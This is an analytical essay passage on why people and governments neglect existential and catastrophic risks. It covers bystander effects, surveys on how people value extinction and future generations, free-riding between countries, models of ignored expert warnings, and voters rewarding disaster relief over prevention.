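Yudkowsky suggests that when an expert calls something a million to one without long records or a well-tested model, the true odds are probably more like 20 to 1. This goes too far if we apply it to every imaginable disaster. The people in the experiment were choosing between two answers, one of which had to be right, and most stories about the end of the world don't start out nearly that plausible. Overconfidence is a good reason to distrust an extreme estimate, but not a reason to give the disaster a 5% chance.

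### Waiting for others to react

Someone can judge a danger correctly and still do nothing because nobody else is doing anything. In one set of experiments, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room. People who were alone reported it 75% of the time. When three people were in the room, someone reported it only 38% of the time. If each of the three had been as likely to act as a person alone, at least one would have reported it about 98% of the time. People who were with two actors who ignored the smoke reported it only 10% of the time.

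Psychologists usually give two explanations. Each person may feel less responsible because someone else could act. Or each may judge the smoke by how the others react, see that they seem calm, and conclude that it isn't dangerous, without realising that the others are doing the same. Selfishness is a poor explanation, because the smoke could have hurt the people who ignored it.

Yudkowsky thinks something similar may happen with existential risk, particularly when someone asks why more people aren't doing something about it if the danger is real. The comparison is reasonable but loose. People in a room have a few minutes and can see only each other's faces, whereas those who worry about existential risk have years to read the evidence, and scientists who are alarmed can say so in public. It is sensible to take some notice of what other people think, since they may know something, but it is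 a mistake to treat their inaction as an informed opinion when they are only watching everyone else.

### From the laboratory to extinction

The main problem with explaining neglect by a list of biases is that the list can explain almost anything. Astronomers have searched for large asteroids with some success, even though the availability heuristic seems to predict that people will ignore them, since nobody has seen one hit the Earth. Films may have made asteroids easy to imagine, but they have also shown plenty of pandemics and nuclear wars. If we count neglect as evidence of one bias and attention as evidence of another, neither helps us much in judging whether biases are the cause.

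The newspaper study avoided this problem by measuring coverage separately and showing that it matched people's errors. A similar test for existential risk would measure how easily people can imagine each disaster, then check whether this predicts how likely they think it is and how much their governments spend on preventing it. Yudkowsky's chapter includes no such test. He also says that people who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Britain will calmly discuss the end of humanity, as if it belonged to fiction or philosophy, but he admits that this is only his impression.

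Researchers also need to know the right answer before they can say that people are wrong. Death records show, for example, that disease kills more people than accidents, but there are no such records for extinction, and the previous section's estimates of the risk from engineered diseases differ by a factor of about 14,000. Someone who thinks the risk is very small may be relying on a faulty shortcut, or may agree with the lower estimates.

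Even a real error may not explain much of the shortfall. By the present-generation standard, scope neglect explains less than one might expect, because people can want protection for themselves without imagining 340 million deaths. In the usual cost-benefit method, officials ask what each person would pay for their own safety, then multiply by the number of people. Insensitivity to the size of a risk, as in the drinking water survey, is a bigger problem because it distorts what people would pay to protect themselves.

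The impartial standard depends much more on large numbers, because most of the value it counts belongs to people far in the future. Someone whose concern barely grows with the number of lives will miss most of the reason to prevent extinction, even if they believe future people matter as much as anyone else. Availability, overconfidence and waiting for others to act can leave people underprotected by either standard, because all three make a danger seem smaller or less urgent than it is, even to the people it could kill.

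## How people value future generations and human extinction

People may neglect the long-run future partly because they misjudge the risks, but some may understand the stakes and still care little about people who will live far in the future. Researchers have therefore asked the public how bad extinction would be and how much future generations matter.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and the student body of Oxford University. In their first study, 78% of 183 Americans said that human extinction would be bad. When participants rated how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent it, the average was 6.0 on a scale of 1 to 7. They also tended to consider funding this work more important than funding areas such as education, health care and social security, with an average rating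 of 5.4, where 4 meant equally important. So most people do not seem indifferent to extinction, at least when asked about it directly.

### Parfit's question put to the public

In their main experiments, Schubert and colleagues adapted Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. They replaced the wars with an unspecified catastrophe, and lowered 99% to 80% so that participants would find it easier to believe that humanity could recover. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked the outcome without a catastrophe best and extinction worst were then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% dying and everyone dying. If only the immediate deaths matter, the first difference is four times as large. The researchers counted anyone who chose the second difference as finding extinction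 "uniquely bad".

They randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions.

- The control version described the three outcomes and nothing else.
- In the zebra version, the catastrophe killed 80% or 100% of the world's zebras.
- In the sterilisation version, it killed nobody but left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children.
- The reminder version told participants to consider the long-term consequences. It explained that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and have a long future, but that extinction would leave no future at all.
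- In the utopia version, humanity goes on to live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression, unless everyone dies. If 80% die, the population first recovers to its original size.

They repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and used the control and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who called reducing existential risk their most important cause. The table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

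| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | | |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Without prompting, fewer than one in four members of the public agreed with Parfit. Each of the other versions raised that share, although the increase among Americans who read the sterilisation version was small and could be due to chance.

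These percentages leave out the 17% of the British control group and 34% of the student control group who ranked the outcomes in some other order. Including them lowers the share who found extinction uniquely bad to 19% of the British group and 24% of the students.

### An oversight or a different view

Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims of the catastrophe and forget about what would come later. People feel less for individual zebras, so they find it easier to think about the species. With sterilisation, there are no deaths to hold their attention, and the reminder directs them to the future explicitly.

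But some participants may have considered the future and disagreed with Parfit. Half of the British participants who read the reminder, and 61% of the Americans, still thought the first difference was greater, which is what someone with a person-affecting view would say. The zebra result may also reflect a real difference in values. Many conservationists care about animals mainly as species, but few people think of other humans that way, and it isn't obvious that they should.

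Participants who read the control version also weren't told whether the survivors would recover. Someone who expects the loss of 80% of humanity to ruin civilisation permanently could share Parfit's values and still choose the first difference. The utopia version specifies a full recovery, so it changes the facts of the scenario as well as directing attention to the future. The reminder's wording, "remember to consider", may also suggest which answer the researchers want.

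Comparing the versions gives a rough breakdown of opinion. About 23% of the British participants found extinction uniquely bad unprompted. The reminder added another 27% and the promise of a wonderful future another 26%, while the remaining 23% still disagreed. The American figures, in the same order, are 19%, 21%, 27% and 33%. These estimates assume that the groups shown different versions were alike and that neither prompt turned anyone against the view that extinction is uniquely bad.

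The people whom the reminder would persuade are the most likely to have made an error. They seem to agree that the long-term consequences matter, but they don't think of them unless prompted. Those who need the promise of utopia are harder to fault, because they may be unsure that the future will be good. In the first study, people on average expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, and those who expected a better future thought extinction would be worse (a correlation of 0.51). The last group appear to disagree with Parfit about what matters.

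Participants also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people resist the first answer that comes to mind. In both public samples, those who did better were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggest that careful thought may lead people towards Parfit's view, but they call for more research. People who do well on such tests differ from others in many ways, so asking the same people before and after they had thought the question over would be more convincing.

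The answers of people committed to reducing existential risk can also be interpreted in two ways. They may have joined the cause because they thought extinction was uniquely bad, as Schubert and colleagues suggest. Or they may have joined for other reasons and later learned the argument that it is, since many were recruited from effective altruism groups and newsletters, where that argument is well known.

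### How concern changes with distance in time

*Moral Future-Thinking*, which reports five studies with 1,652 participants, found that people felt more concern and obligation towards those who will live soon than towards those in the more distant future. The preprint *Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing* found across 15 studies that participants gave future generations less moral concern than they gave to present-day groups that people already care little about, including marginalised people and non-human outgroups. This was true whether participants could give out as much concern as they liked or had to divide a fixed amount, and even among people who usually care deeply about future generations.

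*Intertemporal Empathy Decline* found in four experiments with 4,698 participants that they felt less empathy for suffering that would happen in the future, even though they predicted that it would hurt just as much. They also gave less to a charity that would help people in the future. At least for these participants, the lower concern didn't come from expecting the pain to be milder, as they might if they thought people in the future would be richer or have better medicine.

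The experiments asked about individuals. *The empathy gap that is imperilling future generations*, published in Psyche, argues that the gap is probably even larger for future generations as a whole, because people empathise more easily with one person than with a group. This is less certain than it sounds, because similar claims about single victims have held up poorly in the large replications described in the previous section.

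Distance in time also affects whom people favour. Most people would rather help compatriots than foreigners. Schubert, Caviola, Savulescu and Faber tested whether this preference holds for people who will live far in the future in their chapter "Temporal Distance Reduces Ingroup Favoritism" (2025). Schubert describes their four studies in Tremlett's *Summary thread* (2025).

1. Americans chose between a national charity and a global one that helps whoever needs the money most. The further in the future the recipients would live, the more participants favoured the global charity.
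2. Perhaps participants doubted that the United States would still exist. The researchers therefore told some of them to assume that it would, either 5 or 500 years from now. This reduced the effect somewhat but didn't remove it.
3. Distance in time also weakened people's preference for their local community and for their own family and its descendants.
4. People who favoured their compatriots over foreigners were also more likely to favour present people over future ones.

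Schubert's explanation is that people in the distant future all seem so remote that their nationality makes little further difference. He suggests that thinking more about the long run might make people more cosmopolitan, though he says the studies can't establish this. A choice between two charities shows only which one people prefer, so an American who switches to the global charity for the year 2500 may just care much less about Americans of that time than about Americans today, without caring any more about foreigners. *Moral Future-Thinking* supports this interpretation, since participants' concern fell more steeply for people socially close to them than for strangers.

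It is hard to say how many people hold longtermist beliefs. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Caring for present and future generations alike*, used a questionnaire called the Longtermism Beliefs Scale to identify longtermists in studies with 4,032 participants. But the proportion of people who count as longtermists on such a scale depends on where researchers set the cut-off. About a fifth of the British and American control groups saw extinction as uniquely bad without prompting, which gives another rough indication, but someone can believe that without being a longtermist.

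People's concern for future generations can change. In three studies with 8,775 participants, including a replication in five countries, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) found that appeals to our responsibility to protect future generations led people to extend moral concern to people in the distant future. This suggests that many people's low concern is not a settled conviction. It doesn't show that their original view was mistaken, though, since a skilful appeal can raise concern for almost any group.

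### Impatience, vagueness and doubt

People may care less about future generations because they are impatient. Someone who would rather have $100 today than $150 next year may treat other people's welfare the same way. If so, the people who are most impatient about their own money should care least about future generations. Another possible explanation is that future people are strangers. In that case, the people who care least about strangers today should also care least about future generations.

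In *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, Law, Amormino and colleagues compared the two explanations in a study of 5,801 participants across many laboratories. How much people discounted benefits to socially distant others predicted their judgements about future generations better than how much they discounted later rewards. Impatience may still play some part, but people seem to discount benefits to distant descendants more because those descendants are like strangers to them than because the benefits come later.

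Economists can infer little about how much people value the lives of those living in 2500 from the interest rate people accept on their own savings.

People may also neglect the distant future because it seems vague to them. In the *Moral Future-Thinking* studies, participants who imagined the future more vividly also cared more about it, though caring about it may equally have led them to imagine it in more detail. Psychologists have found that people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones, in terms of principles and character rather than circumstances.

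Distance in time may sometimes make people more moral about the future. *Temporal Distance and Moral Concerns* (2009) found that people judged questionable behaviour more harshly if it would happen in the distant future than if it would happen soon, and that they had stronger intentions to help in the distant future. These results don't contradict the studies of empathy, because judging someone's misconduct is different from sympathising with a victim. Distance may strengthen people's principles while weakening their feelings. Someone affected in both ways would readily agree that we ought to protect future generations, but still give most of their money to people they can picture.

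People might also do nothing because they doubt that they can help, even if they think humanity can. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 92% of 185 Americans thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. In a separate survey, 251 Americans rated how far different groups could meaningfully reduce it, from 1 to 7, and gave governments an average of 5.8, companies 4.9 and typical citizens 3.0. Coleman and colleagues add that people may believe the risk can be reduced in principle but doubt that anyone knows which measures would work.

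### What people say and what they would pay

People say they want much more legal protection for future generations than they think exists. *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (Martínez and Winter, 2023), a working paper that became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, reports wide support for such protection among both legal experts and the public. Martínez and Winter's two main surveys covered over 500 legal academics in the English-speaking world and over 1,000 American adults, as they describe in Verfassungsblog's *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (2022).

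Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protects various groups, and how much it should. They wanted about two and a half to three times as much protection for people in the far future as they thought existed, which was roughly as much as they thought living people already have. The gap was wider than for any other group in the surveys, including animals and the environment, and both liberals and conservatives wanted much more protection for future people. About 75% of the legal academics surveyed agreed that the law has feasible and predictable ways to influence the future more than 100 years ahead, but only 41% agreed for more than 1,000 years ahead.

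Martínez and Winter overstate this finding by calling it a democratic mandate. Participants could give every group a high score without accepting less protection for another group, higher taxes or worse hospitals. Legal experts also aren't necessarily experts on whether a statute will still matter in 3022.

In surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the priority people gave to preventing extinction depended heavily on the form of the question. In 2022, 63% of their 185 American participants agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In 2024, they asked the other 251 Americans to rank eight issues. Extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. Participants disagreed more about where to rank extinction than about where to rank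 any other issue.

Participants in the 2022 survey also estimated what share of the world's income goes towards reducing extinction risk, and said what share should. The median answers were 2% and 11%. World income was then about $100 trillion a year, so 2% would be $2 trillion, or 20,000 times Ord's narrow estimate of $100 million. Many people are bad at estimating small percentages, and a broader definition of spending would shrink the error. But if people think the world spends anything like that much, they have less reason to demand more.

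The 11% is weak evidence of willingness to pay. The world already spends about that share of its income on health care, which the later participants ranked far above preventing extinction. The figure was also a share of everyone's income, and nobody answering had to give up any of their own.

Most people don't seem to reach their priorities by calculation. The median American in the 2022 survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% before preventing it should be society's top priority. For 143 people in China, the figures were 15% and 40%. Coleman and colleagues then tried to lower this threshold. They first asked half of a group of 1,000 Americans how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it should be the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but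 it hardly changed how participants ranked reducing extinction risk against five current issues, such as health care and homelessness. A short course in expected value didn't change another group's priorities either.

Coleman and colleagues' own results give some reason to doubt their view that these priorities may be relatively fixed. Participants who received no special instruction averaged +0.5 in the first experiment and −0.7 in the second, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risk). The experiments took place only two months apart and compared extinction with the same five issues, but participants answered different questions beforehand. If that is why the results differ, people's priorities depend partly on what a survey has just made them think about.

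By the present-generation standard, these results suggest a gap between values and action. Most people think extinction would be bad, believe governments could make it less likely, and want to spend more on preventing it, so a lack of concern for future people need not be the reason governments underspend. By the impartial standard, people's values explain more of the shortfall. Some people overlook the long-term consequences until someone mentions them, an error that a reminder can correct. But many others would still put poverty and hospitals first, and these experiments don't show that they have reasoned badly.

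## Why countries and generations leave protection to others

A government can judge a danger correctly, want to keep its people safe, and still spend too little on protecting them. Preventing extinction is a global public good. It benefits every country, including those that don't help pay for it, so each government does best when others pay.

### A worked example

Suppose a programme costs 100 and prevents expected losses of 1,000, spread equally across 20 countries. The world gains ten times what it spends, but each country gains only 50, so no country will pay for it alone.

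The countries could agree to share the bill. If all 20 take part, each pays 5 to gain 50, and even a group of three could pay 33 each and come out ahead. Whether they keep such an agreement depends partly on how the programme works. If it achieves nothing until it is fully funded, a country that drops out of a 20-country agreement loses 50 to save 5. But if countries can buy protection a little at a time, a country that drops out saves 5 and loses only 2.5, because the other 19 still pay for most of the programme. Each country is then better off not paying, whatever the others do.

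Now suppose that only a fifth of the benefit goes to people who are alive today. A government that counts only its living citizens sees a gain of 10, which is 1% of the total benefit. Together the 20 countries would still gain 200 by spending 100, but now at least 11 of them must share the cost for each to come out ahead. If less than a tenth of the benefit went to the living, even all 20 together would reject the programme.

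If the governments miss a gain of 200 for their living citizens because each waits for the others to act, they fail the present-generation standard. If they reject a programme that would bring the living only 80, they fail only the impartial standard, and no agreement between countries would lead them to accept it.

### Why future people can't make a deal

Countries can influence each other by sharing costs, trading favours, restricting imports, or refusing to cooperate with a government that breaks its word. People who will live in 2300 can do none of this, nor can they vote against us or sue us if we fail to protect them.

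In the Australian Treasury lecture on human extinction, the economist and politician Andrew Leigh points out that there is no market in which future people could show how much they would pay to exist. Their interests affect policy only through the values of people alive now. Even an official appointed to represent them gets the job and its powers from the living. Leigh accepts that this counts as a failure only if we give weight to future people's welfare.

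A government can borrow to pay for protection today, leaving part of the debt to the later taxpayers who will benefit. But living voters decide how to spend the borrowed money, and they may prefer to spend it on themselves. Parents' concern for their children and grandchildren is a stronger safeguard, though it covers decades rather than centuries.

### Dangerous inventions and their safeguards

Leigh describes extinction risk as depending on the stock of dangerous capability, such as the ability to design a new pathogen, and the stock of defences, such as disease surveillance and secure laboratories. A society can make itself safer by slowing the growth of dangerous capability or speeding up the growth of defences.

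He argues that markets reward dangerous capability more than defence. A company that builds a more powerful technology keeps much of the profit, while other people bear most of the small risk of disaster. If it develops a safeguard instead, its rivals and people not yet born may get most of the benefit without paying. Governments have similar incentives, because a new weapon gives its owner an advantage, while a method for preventing laboratory accidents protects everyone.

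The argument is persuasive, but Leigh doesn't measure the difference, and the argument doesn't apply to every kind of defence. People pay for car brakes and antivirus software because these protect the buyer. Drug companies earned a great deal from Covid-19 vaccines, though largely by selling to governments once the pandemic had begun. The incentive to underinvest is strongest for defences such as early disease surveillance, where most of the people protected are not customers.

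### The tragedy of the uncommons

Leigh illustrates the harm delay can do with the people of Easter Island, who cut down their forests until they had no wood for fishing canoes, and the Norse settlers in Greenland, who kept raising cattle as the climate cooled. He takes both cases from Jared Diamond's book *Collapse*. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, reviewing the book in the *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* (2005), objected that Diamond had mostly chosen societies that failed and so couldn't test what separates them from societies that succeed.

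Easter Island's forest was a commons, a resource that many people share and each has a reason to overuse. Wiener pointed out that Elinor Ostrom and other researchers have found many communities that manage their commons well. People usually have some warning of overuse, because catches shrink or timber becomes expensive, and this gives them time to set limits, watch each other and punish anyone who takes too much.

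Catastrophes such as a large asteroid strike or the release of an engineered pathogen may come without any such warning. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, distinguishes the neglect of these rare disasters from the tragedy of the commons, which societies can overcome by learning from experience. Nobody can learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors. He thinks this inability to learn is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty is. A government that is unsure about a fishing policy can still change it if it turns out badly.

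This contrast is sharper for some risks than for others. People can learn from a laboratory accident that kills three people, and geologists can study the craters of past asteroids. Neither kind of evidence exists for a technology that nobody has built yet. Precautions can also backfire, as Wiener warned in his 2005 review. An attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into several pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth.

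Wiener blames the neglect partly on the psychology of memory and large numbers, and partly on what he calls underdeterrence. Courts normally deter carelessness by making people pay for the harm they cause, but this works badly for very large disasters. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $1 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on safety.

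If a disaster would kill everyone, a company that risks causing it can expect to pay no damages for it, because no one would be left to sue or to hear the case. The company's owners would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but they may weigh only their own lives against the profits.

A government could make companies pay before anything goes wrong, by requiring insurance or taxing the risk they create. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* suggests another method for AI companies. After a smaller accident, a court would add punitive damages if the precautions that would have prevented it would also have reduced the risk of a disaster too big to insure. The post acknowledges that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

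### Why honest warnings may not help

The public often worries more than experts do about familiar dangers, but Wiener thinks that experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes. Experts may not be able to solve this by sharing what they know. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2021) argues that even rational listeners may ignore an honest warning.

In Colo's model, N contributors each choose how much greenhouse gas to emit. We can think of them as countries. Each one keeps the benefit of its own emissions, but everyone suffers the damage. If country i emits eᵢ, its welfare is

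uᵢ = eᵢ − (ω/β) × (e₁^β + e₂^β + … + e_N^β)

Here ω is the severity of climate damage, which lies between a and b, and β (greater than 1) sets how steeply damage rises with emissions. A scientist knows ω and can announce it, but the countries can't check what she says. She wants the best outcome for everyone combined.

Each country considers only the damage to itself. The scientist considers the damage to all N of them, so she wants each country to act as if the severity were N times as high as it is. That gives her a reason to exaggerate, and the countries know it.

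Suppose severity could be anything from 1 to 10, with every value equally likely, and there are six countries. Without information, they assume the average, 5.5. Even if the true severity is 1, the scientist wants them to act as if it were 6. She therefore always wants them to be more worried than they are, so they learn nothing from her warnings, even the true ones. With only three countries, she would want them to act as if a severity of 1 were 3. That is below the 5.5 they assume, so she would sometimes have reason to reassure them, and they might believe her.

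In general, no information gets through if

N ≥ ½ × (1 + b/a)

Colo also finds that communication fails with as few as two countries if β is 2 or less, which he describes as low damage.

Uncertainty about existential risk is enormous. The estimates of extinction risk from engineered diseases discussed earlier, for example, differ by a factor of about 14,000. If b/a were that large, the first condition would require about 7,000 contributors. There are far fewer governments than that and far more citizens, so experts might be able to inform governments even if the public ignores them. *Communication Failure* (Colo and Pommey, 2026), which presents a more general version of the model, likewise suggests that warnings may reach a small group of political decision-makers, and that admitting uncertainty can make experts more credible.

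Colo calls the failure of communication a second tragedy of the commons, because countries emit too much and also decide without the facts. But his equations don't support this when there are many countries. They imply that accurate information raises average welfare only if the number of countries, N, is smaller than β. With 20 countries and a β of 2, believing the scientist would make things worse on average. When she reported that damage was mild, every country would emit more, and most of the harm from each country's extra emissions would fall on other countries. Similarly, in Colo and Pommey's example, information doesn't improve welfare once there are enough contributors, even if people believe it.

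The model also leaves out several things that help experts persuade people. Scientists have reputations to protect, they can disagree with each other in public, and other people can check some of their evidence. Colo and Pommey acknowledge this and describe their model as an extreme case. They think it fits climate science best around 1990, when most of the evidence came from computer models and ancient ice that the public could not check.

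Colo and Pommey cite experiments in which people's trust in a speaker depended on whether the speaker seemed expert and seemed to share their interests. Once the researchers allowed for both, party loyalty made no further difference. This fits the model, but people might distrust someone with different interests without reasoning about public goods. Colo and Pommey propose a better test of whether people trust experts less about global problems than about local ones, such as a polluted river, but they don't report any results from one. For now, the model shows that rational people could ignore true warnings, but it doesn't show that people ignore them for the reason it describes.

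### When cooperation has worked

Countries have sometimes cooperated successfully. They phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, eradicated smallpox, and found nearly all the largest asteroids that pass near the Earth. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett argues that the prospects for cooperation depend on how individual countries' efforts combine.

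| What protection depends on | Example | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The best single effort | Finding and deflecting asteroids | At least one capable country has to gain enough to pay |
| The weakest effort | Eradicating smallpox | Every country has to succeed, including the poorest |
| The total of all efforts | Protecting the ozone layer | Each country gains by leaving the work to others |
| Everyone holding back | Not creating dangerous pathogens | One country or group can endanger the rest |

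Asteroid detection is the easiest case because one country can search the sky for everyone. The United States has paid for most of the work. Other countries have contributed little, but this hardly matters if the search gets done.

Smallpox was harder, because a single country with an outbreak could reinfect its neighbours. But that also gave rich countries a reason to help poor ones. The international campaign, which began in earnest in 1967, cost about $300 million in total. The United States alone had been spending about $150 million a year to protect itself from a disease it no longer had, and it could safely stop only when smallpox was gone everywhere.

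Free-riding was less of a problem for the ozone layer than might be expected, given that every country's emissions add to the damage. In the 1980s, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the planned cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, even if no other country took part. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that did not join, and rich countries later agreed to help poor ones pay for substitutes.

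The economist Mancur Olson predicted that large groups would usually fail to provide public goods. Wiener wrote in his 2005 review that the ozone treaty implied either that Olson was wrong or that the treaty served special interests. The American estimate suggests another explanation. In Olson's theory, a member of a group will provide a public good alone if its own share of the benefit is large enough.

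All three successes also had advantages that efforts against many existential risks lack. Smallpox had millions of visible victims. Scientists could measure the hole in the ozone layer, so governments didn't have to rely on forecasts alone. Astronomers can count the asteroids they have found and estimate how many are left.

Experiments by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg suggest why it matters to know how much is needed to prevent a disaster. Groups of players had to contribute enough money between them to avoid a shared disaster. They usually succeeded when they knew the exact amount required, because each player could see that holding back would ruin everyone, but they usually failed when the amount was uncertain. Governments deciding how much to spend on laboratory security are closer to the second case, because nobody knows how much would be enough to prevent an engineered pandemic.

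### When one country gains enough to act alone

Suppose one large country in the worked example receives 30% of the benefit instead of 5%. It gains 300, so it will pay the full 100 even if nobody else contributes. Every country is then protected, though the others pay nothing.

The large country would still buy too little protection. If a second programme also costs 100 but prevents losses of only 250, the country's share of the benefit is 75 and it will refuse, even though the world would gain. It would also refuse the first programme if it counted only the fifth of the benefit that goes to people now alive, since its gain would then be 60. So a large country acting in its own interest can fund the best measures but not every worthwhile one, and it funds fewer if its government ignores future generations.

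The United States is in a similar position. If Shulman and Thornley are right that their $400 billion package is worth about $517 billion to living Americans, the US government should buy it whatever other countries do. So free-riding cannot explain why a well-informed government that cared only about its own living citizens would refuse it.

It explains the behaviour of smaller countries much better. Australia has about 8% as many people as the United States. If we value Australians' safety at the same rate, the package is worth about $41 billion to those now living, roughly a tenth of what it costs. Australia would be foolish to buy it alone, and Leigh suggests it instead specialise in one area, such as biosecurity, and share the work with others.

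Even a very large country can't buy every kind of protection. The United States can search for asteroids alone and make its own laboratories safer, but spending more at home won't stop another government from creating a dangerous pathogen. If the main risks come from new technology, countries need agreements to limit its development, and a government may reasonably fear that its rivals will cheat.

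Free-riding is therefore a good explanation for weak treaties, low spending by small countries, and the failure to fund measures that are worthwhile only when many countries share the cost. It is a poor explanation for the American shortfall that Shulman and Thornley describe. Their estimate of the benefits may be too high, but if it is roughly right, the shortfall must have domestic causes, either in how Americans judge the risks or in what their politicians and officials gain by preventing disasters.

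## Why voters, officials and researchers favour short horizons

If free-riding between countries can't explain why the United States spends so little on preventing catastrophes, perhaps American politicians gain little by preventing them. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested this idea on floods, storms and other natural disasters, which happen often enough to affect election results.

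### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra studied nearly every US county across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, comparing the vote for the president's party with federal disaster spending in the county over the previous three years. Relief spending went mostly to people who had suffered losses, such as farmers whose crops had failed. Preparedness spending paid for projects like flood control and earthquake planning. They followed the same counties over time and allowed for national swings, so they could see whether the president's party did better in a county when that county received more money than usual.

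Raising disaster relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points. On average, each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

The US federal government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004. Relief spending rose from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 in the three years before the 2004 election. Preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person, excluding firefighting grants that were mostly a response to terrorism.

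Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of preparedness by checking whether counties that received more of it suffered less damage afterwards. They found that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Average damage was $47 billion per cycle, so 1% more spending, or $6.7 million, prevented about $49.4 million of damage, which is $7.37 for each dollar spent. They put the total at about $15 per dollar when they included later cycles and allowed for interest and for defences wearing out.

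The published margin of error for the $15 figure implies a range of roughly $3 to $27, though even $3 is a good return on a dollar. The figure is also an average for past projects. If governments build the most useful defences first, the next dollar will return less than that average.

Healy and Malhotra then tested several explanations for why voters reward only relief.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
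|---|---|---|
| Voters can't tell which president paid for a project | Count only projects that began and ended within one presidential term | Still no reward for preparedness |
| Voters notice only large projects | Look for a level of spending above which votes increase | No such level |
| Voters remember only recent spending | Count only the year before the election | Similar results |
| Voters prefer money paid to individuals | Separate payments to individuals from collective spending | Only relief paid to individuals won votes |

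Collective relief, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did, so voters may be rewarding politicians for sending them money rather than for acting after a disaster. The data can't fully separate these explanations, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals.

The third test is also weaker than it seems. It shows that voters don't forget relief within three years, but it doesn't measure how much they value protection they will need in twenty years.

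### Whether voters oppose prevention

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that researchers have wrongly inferred from these election results that voters don't want prevention. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% said the government should prioritise prevention and 20% chose relief. Most Republicans and most people with little trust in government also chose prevention.

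The participants then considered an imaginary governor running for re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Prevention spending raised the share who would "definitely" vote for the governor by 9.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for relief spending.

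Supporting prevention in a survey is easy, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Between 1990 and 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures purely about disaster preparedness to voters in general elections, and voters approved 82% of them. Over a similar period, voters approved 75% of measures of any kind that legislatures put to them. With only 11 preparedness measures, one more defeat would have erased the difference, and some of these votes came soon after a disaster. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with widespread hostility to prevention.

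The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but don't know who provided it. The survey told people what the governor had done. Outside the survey, residents of a flooded town hear a lot about relief and very little about a drainage project finished three years earlier. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) reports on another study suggesting that some people oppose this spending because they don't know its benefits, rather than because they lack experience with disasters.

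Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. A legislator who believes this has little reason to publicise prevention, so voters don't hear about work they might reward.

A president who pays for flood defences gains few votes. If voters' ignorance is the reason, publicity could help. In the late 1990s, a US federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters, and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to them in those communities' counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways.

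### Short terms and invisible successes

Even attentive voters would struggle to judge whether prevention works. The measures in the earlier example cut the yearly chance of a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 from 1% to 0.8%, which lowers the chance over a four-year presidential term from about 3.9% to 3.2%. A president who pays for them will probably see no such pandemic, and would probably have seen none without them. The measures prevent one pandemic every 500 years on average, so nobody could tell from one president's record whether they had worked.

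The costs of protecting future people are immediate and may fall on a small group. Suppose a safety rule costs each of 500 laboratories $1 million a year and is worth $3 a year to each of 340 million Americans. Each year the public gains about $1 billion and the laboratories lose $500 million. Each laboratory has good reason to hire a lobbyist, but hardly anyone will spend an afternoon campaigning for $3. If most of the benefit goes to people who aren't yet born, even fewer of the people who benefit can campaign.

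These incentives don't always lead to too little prevention. After the September 11 attacks, the US government spent heavily on airport security, which every passenger can see. Healy and Malhotra suggest it may have spent too much.

### Impatience or distrust

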